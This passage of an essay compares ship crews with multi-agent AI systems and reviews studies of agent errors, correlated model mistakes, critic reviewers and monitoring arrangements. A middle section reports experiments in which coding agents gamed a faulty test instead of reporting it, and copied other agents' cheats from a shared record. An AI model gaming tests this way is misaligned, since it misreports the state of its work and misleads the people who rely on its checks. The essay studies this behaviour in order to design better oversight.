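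Withholding information in this way made up only 1.7 per cent of the failures, while going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking made up 11.7 per cent. These figures are rough, since people labelled some of the transcripts and a model labelled the rest. The systems also ran on models that are now old. The list of failure types is incomplete too. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures recorded on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that 63 per cent of them didn't fit any type on the list.

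A study of failures alone can't show how many mistakes the agents caught. Seifert and Hutchins learned about error correction from teams that did their job well, and *MASIF* (2026) similarly examines AI agents' errors in successful runs as well as failed ones.

A more direct test of access is to vary how much of the evidence the same checker sees. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) does this with a method from Google in which a fresh agent reviews a software design without seeing the conversation that produced it. Farrag planted nine mistakes in each of 47 public design documents and had a model write the conversations in which a developer had supposedly agreed to the designs. In one case, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes. Separate sessions of one model then reviewed each document, some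 with the conversation and some without it.

| Kind of mistake | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| The document left out an agreed decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document contradicted something that only the conversation recorded | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document contradicted itself, got a fact wrong or missed a case | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The middle row mostly confirms that the experiment worked as intended, because Farrag had discarded contradictions that a reader could spot without the conversation. The first row is a fairer test, and it shows a large benefit from access to the conversation. Reading the conversation did not noticeably distract the reviewers from mistakes in the document itself. But the conversations contained the correct decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether reading the developer and drafting agent's reasoning could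 lead a reviewer to accept a bad idea they had talked each other into.

### Attention has to come from somewhere

A model doesn't get tired, but it checks little unless prompted. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that coding agents ran a recognisable check after only 6 to 14 per cent of their rounds of editing before they edited again or finished. On a ship, the recorder can glance at the plotter's line while waiting for a bearing, but an AI worker uses tokens every time it looks at a colleague's work.

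In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let teams of up to five agents choose their own programming subtasks instead of assigning them in advance. The typical self-organising team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while the typical team with assigned work reached 1.36 times. The self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with four. Their agents edited the same file simultaneously, overwrote one another's work or began subtasks before the ones they depended on were finished. Coordination also used tokens, and in some rounds the agents only exchanged messages.

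Part of the problem is the number of possible conversations. Five agents form ten pairs and ten agents form 45, whereas a coordinator needs only one link to each agent. The self-organising teams did have one advantage, which was that agents could help with one another's jobs, as Hutchins saw people do on the ships. When an agent was slow, others could pick up the remaining work, so the typical wait for the slowest agent in a round fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4.

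### When different models make the same mistake

Ten copies of one model provide much less than ten opinions. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth from *n*, the number of members, and ρ, the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A group of *n* members is worth *n* opinions if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only one if they always err on the same questions (ρ = 1). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model. Ten such agents are therefore worth about 1.4 opinions (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). When ten traded their forecasts in a simulated market, the market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent for one agent alone.

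AI workers that use models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

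Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with unrelated errors. If two judges are each wrong on eight questions in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on fewer than one. At 7.7 times that rate, the second judge misses about five of the first one's eight mistakes.

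Adding weaker models made the errors more varied and improved the vote a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right on 91.5 per cent of the questions instead of 90. The small models made many more errors than the strong ones on this set, and GPT, Claude and Grok alone did better than the mixed group, at 93.3 per cent. On a second set of questions, the mixed group scored 71.3 per cent and those three scored 68. But small models' errors don't reliably differ from one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 answers from different models to estimation questions were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

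Voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That was about two and a half times the number predicted from correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a large group will all be wrong together.

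Some of these shared errors may come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer. But a few flawed questions are unlikely to explain correlations as high as 0.56. People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

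### A separate checker

A checker that shares most of a worker's blind spots can still catch errors in the ones it doesn't share. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking coding agents' work, using seven models on two sets of programming tasks. In some, the agent checked its own work. In others, a different model with an empty context window acted as a *critic*. It received the task and the agent's changes, and it could run the program. The critic reported what it found, and the agent made the corrections.

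| Arrangement | Average gain on Terminal-Bench | Average gain on SWE-bench | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent at the start to check its work | 1.2 to 3.3 points | −1.1 to 3.9 points | Within about 8% |
| Rejecting its first attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | About 50% to 75% more |
| Sending the work to a critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | Up to 25% more |

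The critic was clearly better value than self-checking, but the best form of self-checking was nearly as accurate. Part of the critic's benefit may therefore come simply from sending the agent back to work it considered finished. Results also varied a lot. On SWE-bench, the critic raised one model's score by 14 to 21 points and lowered another's in two of the four versions.

The critic had a fresh context and was a different model from the agent. Other studies suggest that the fresh context alone adds little. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model reviewing work in a new session found about as many errors as one reviewing it in the original session, with differences within six percentage points for all five kinds of error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared a fresh session with the best reviewer from another model. The other model found 58 per cent of factual errors and 53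 per cent of inconsistencies, while the fresh session found 48 and 37 per cent. However, the other model raised more false alarms on code.

The number of errors a checker finds is a poor measure of its value because it leaves out false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own work caught the most errors but also rejected 35 per cent of the right answers. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another family of models. The self-reviews did little damage, mainly because the worker usually returned the same right answer after a wrong rejection, and a worker that changed its answer after every rejection would have done worse.

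The checker also has to understand the work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three models it examined closely, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems. People may still offer the perspective most different from an AI worker's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes agents that examined 72 student research projects. The agents reliably found problems in the code and data but missed problems of interpretation, so they complemented the human reviewers.

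### When agents copy what they see

A shared record lets workers catch one another's mistakes, but it also lets them copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, recording the design and predictions of each beforehand. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy a particular test. Agents that wrote such code counted as cheating.

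Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their colleagues' earlier programs, each labelled as accepted if it had passed the tests. When the file contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated, but 94 per cent did after seeing a cheating program labelled as accepted.

The cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions which explained that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

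In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared file, nearly all labelled as rejected. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 cheated. A sailor on a navigation team who overhears a correction may learn how to avoid the mistake, but these agents could learn from a rejected program how to pass the test.

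Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and the labels did strongly affect copying, which fell from 96 per cent to 68 when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests a simpler explanation as well, that only a cheating program could pass. Cheating might spread less in ordinary work, where an honest solution normally succeeds.

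Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the smaller experiments, because the agents' own choices partly determined who had a cheating neighbour, and some problems may have made all agents more likely to cheat.

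Honest colleagues could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that had already been accepted into the record. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

Starting with a fresh context also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent. A limited context can therefore keep an agent from picking up another's bad habits, but it also deprives the agent of useful experience.

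Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A shared record therefore need not spread cheating, but this result may not hold for other tasks or other versions of Claude. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Which arrangements to borrow from crews

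The evidence best supports giving the checker direct access to the source data. Farrag's reviewers found many more omissions when they could read the original agreement, and Zhang's critics could run the program instead of relying on the agent's account of it. In the library's job, the checker should measure the exported records and read the data officer's email, not just confirm that the task record is consistent.

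The case for having workers answer independently before they discuss is good but less direct. An agent can't copy a cheat it hasn't seen. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes a forecasting question on which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, although that is a single case. Working apart can't remove mistakes the models share from training, but it does preserve disagreements, which a harness could use to decide what to check against the source. On the Colombian law questions, at least one model nearly always had the right answer, but counting votes often failed to pick it out.

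The evidence partly supports using a monitor that doesn't do the work, like the evaluator on some ships. Zhang's critics helped without being able to edit the program, but the experiment had no critics that could edit, so the rule against editing rests on the analogy with crews. What the monitor checks matters more than whether a team has one. In ChatDev, one of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, the checking agents approved a chess program that allowed illegal moves, because they checked little more than whether the code would compile. Adding a check against the overall purpose of each program raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. Extra stages don't guarantee a better review. Google's five-stage process took five times as long as a single reviewer with the same document, and found 45 per cent of Farrag's planted mistakes, compared with 50 per cent for the single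 reviewer.

The case for read-back among AI workers rests only on the analogy with crews. Before starting, a worker would restate its instructions, and whoever had issued them would compare the two versions. Google's process includes a similar step, in which a fresh agent paraphrases the design, but Farrag tested that step only together with the other stages. The many failures in which agents acted on a wrong assumption suggest that read-back could help, but none of these studies measured its effect. The library's upload worker might write, "I will send 1,500 uploads of 40 records, avoiding 02:00." The planning worker could then see that the data officer's approval was missing. As in the cockpit, read-back would not catch a wrong figure that both sides had accepted.
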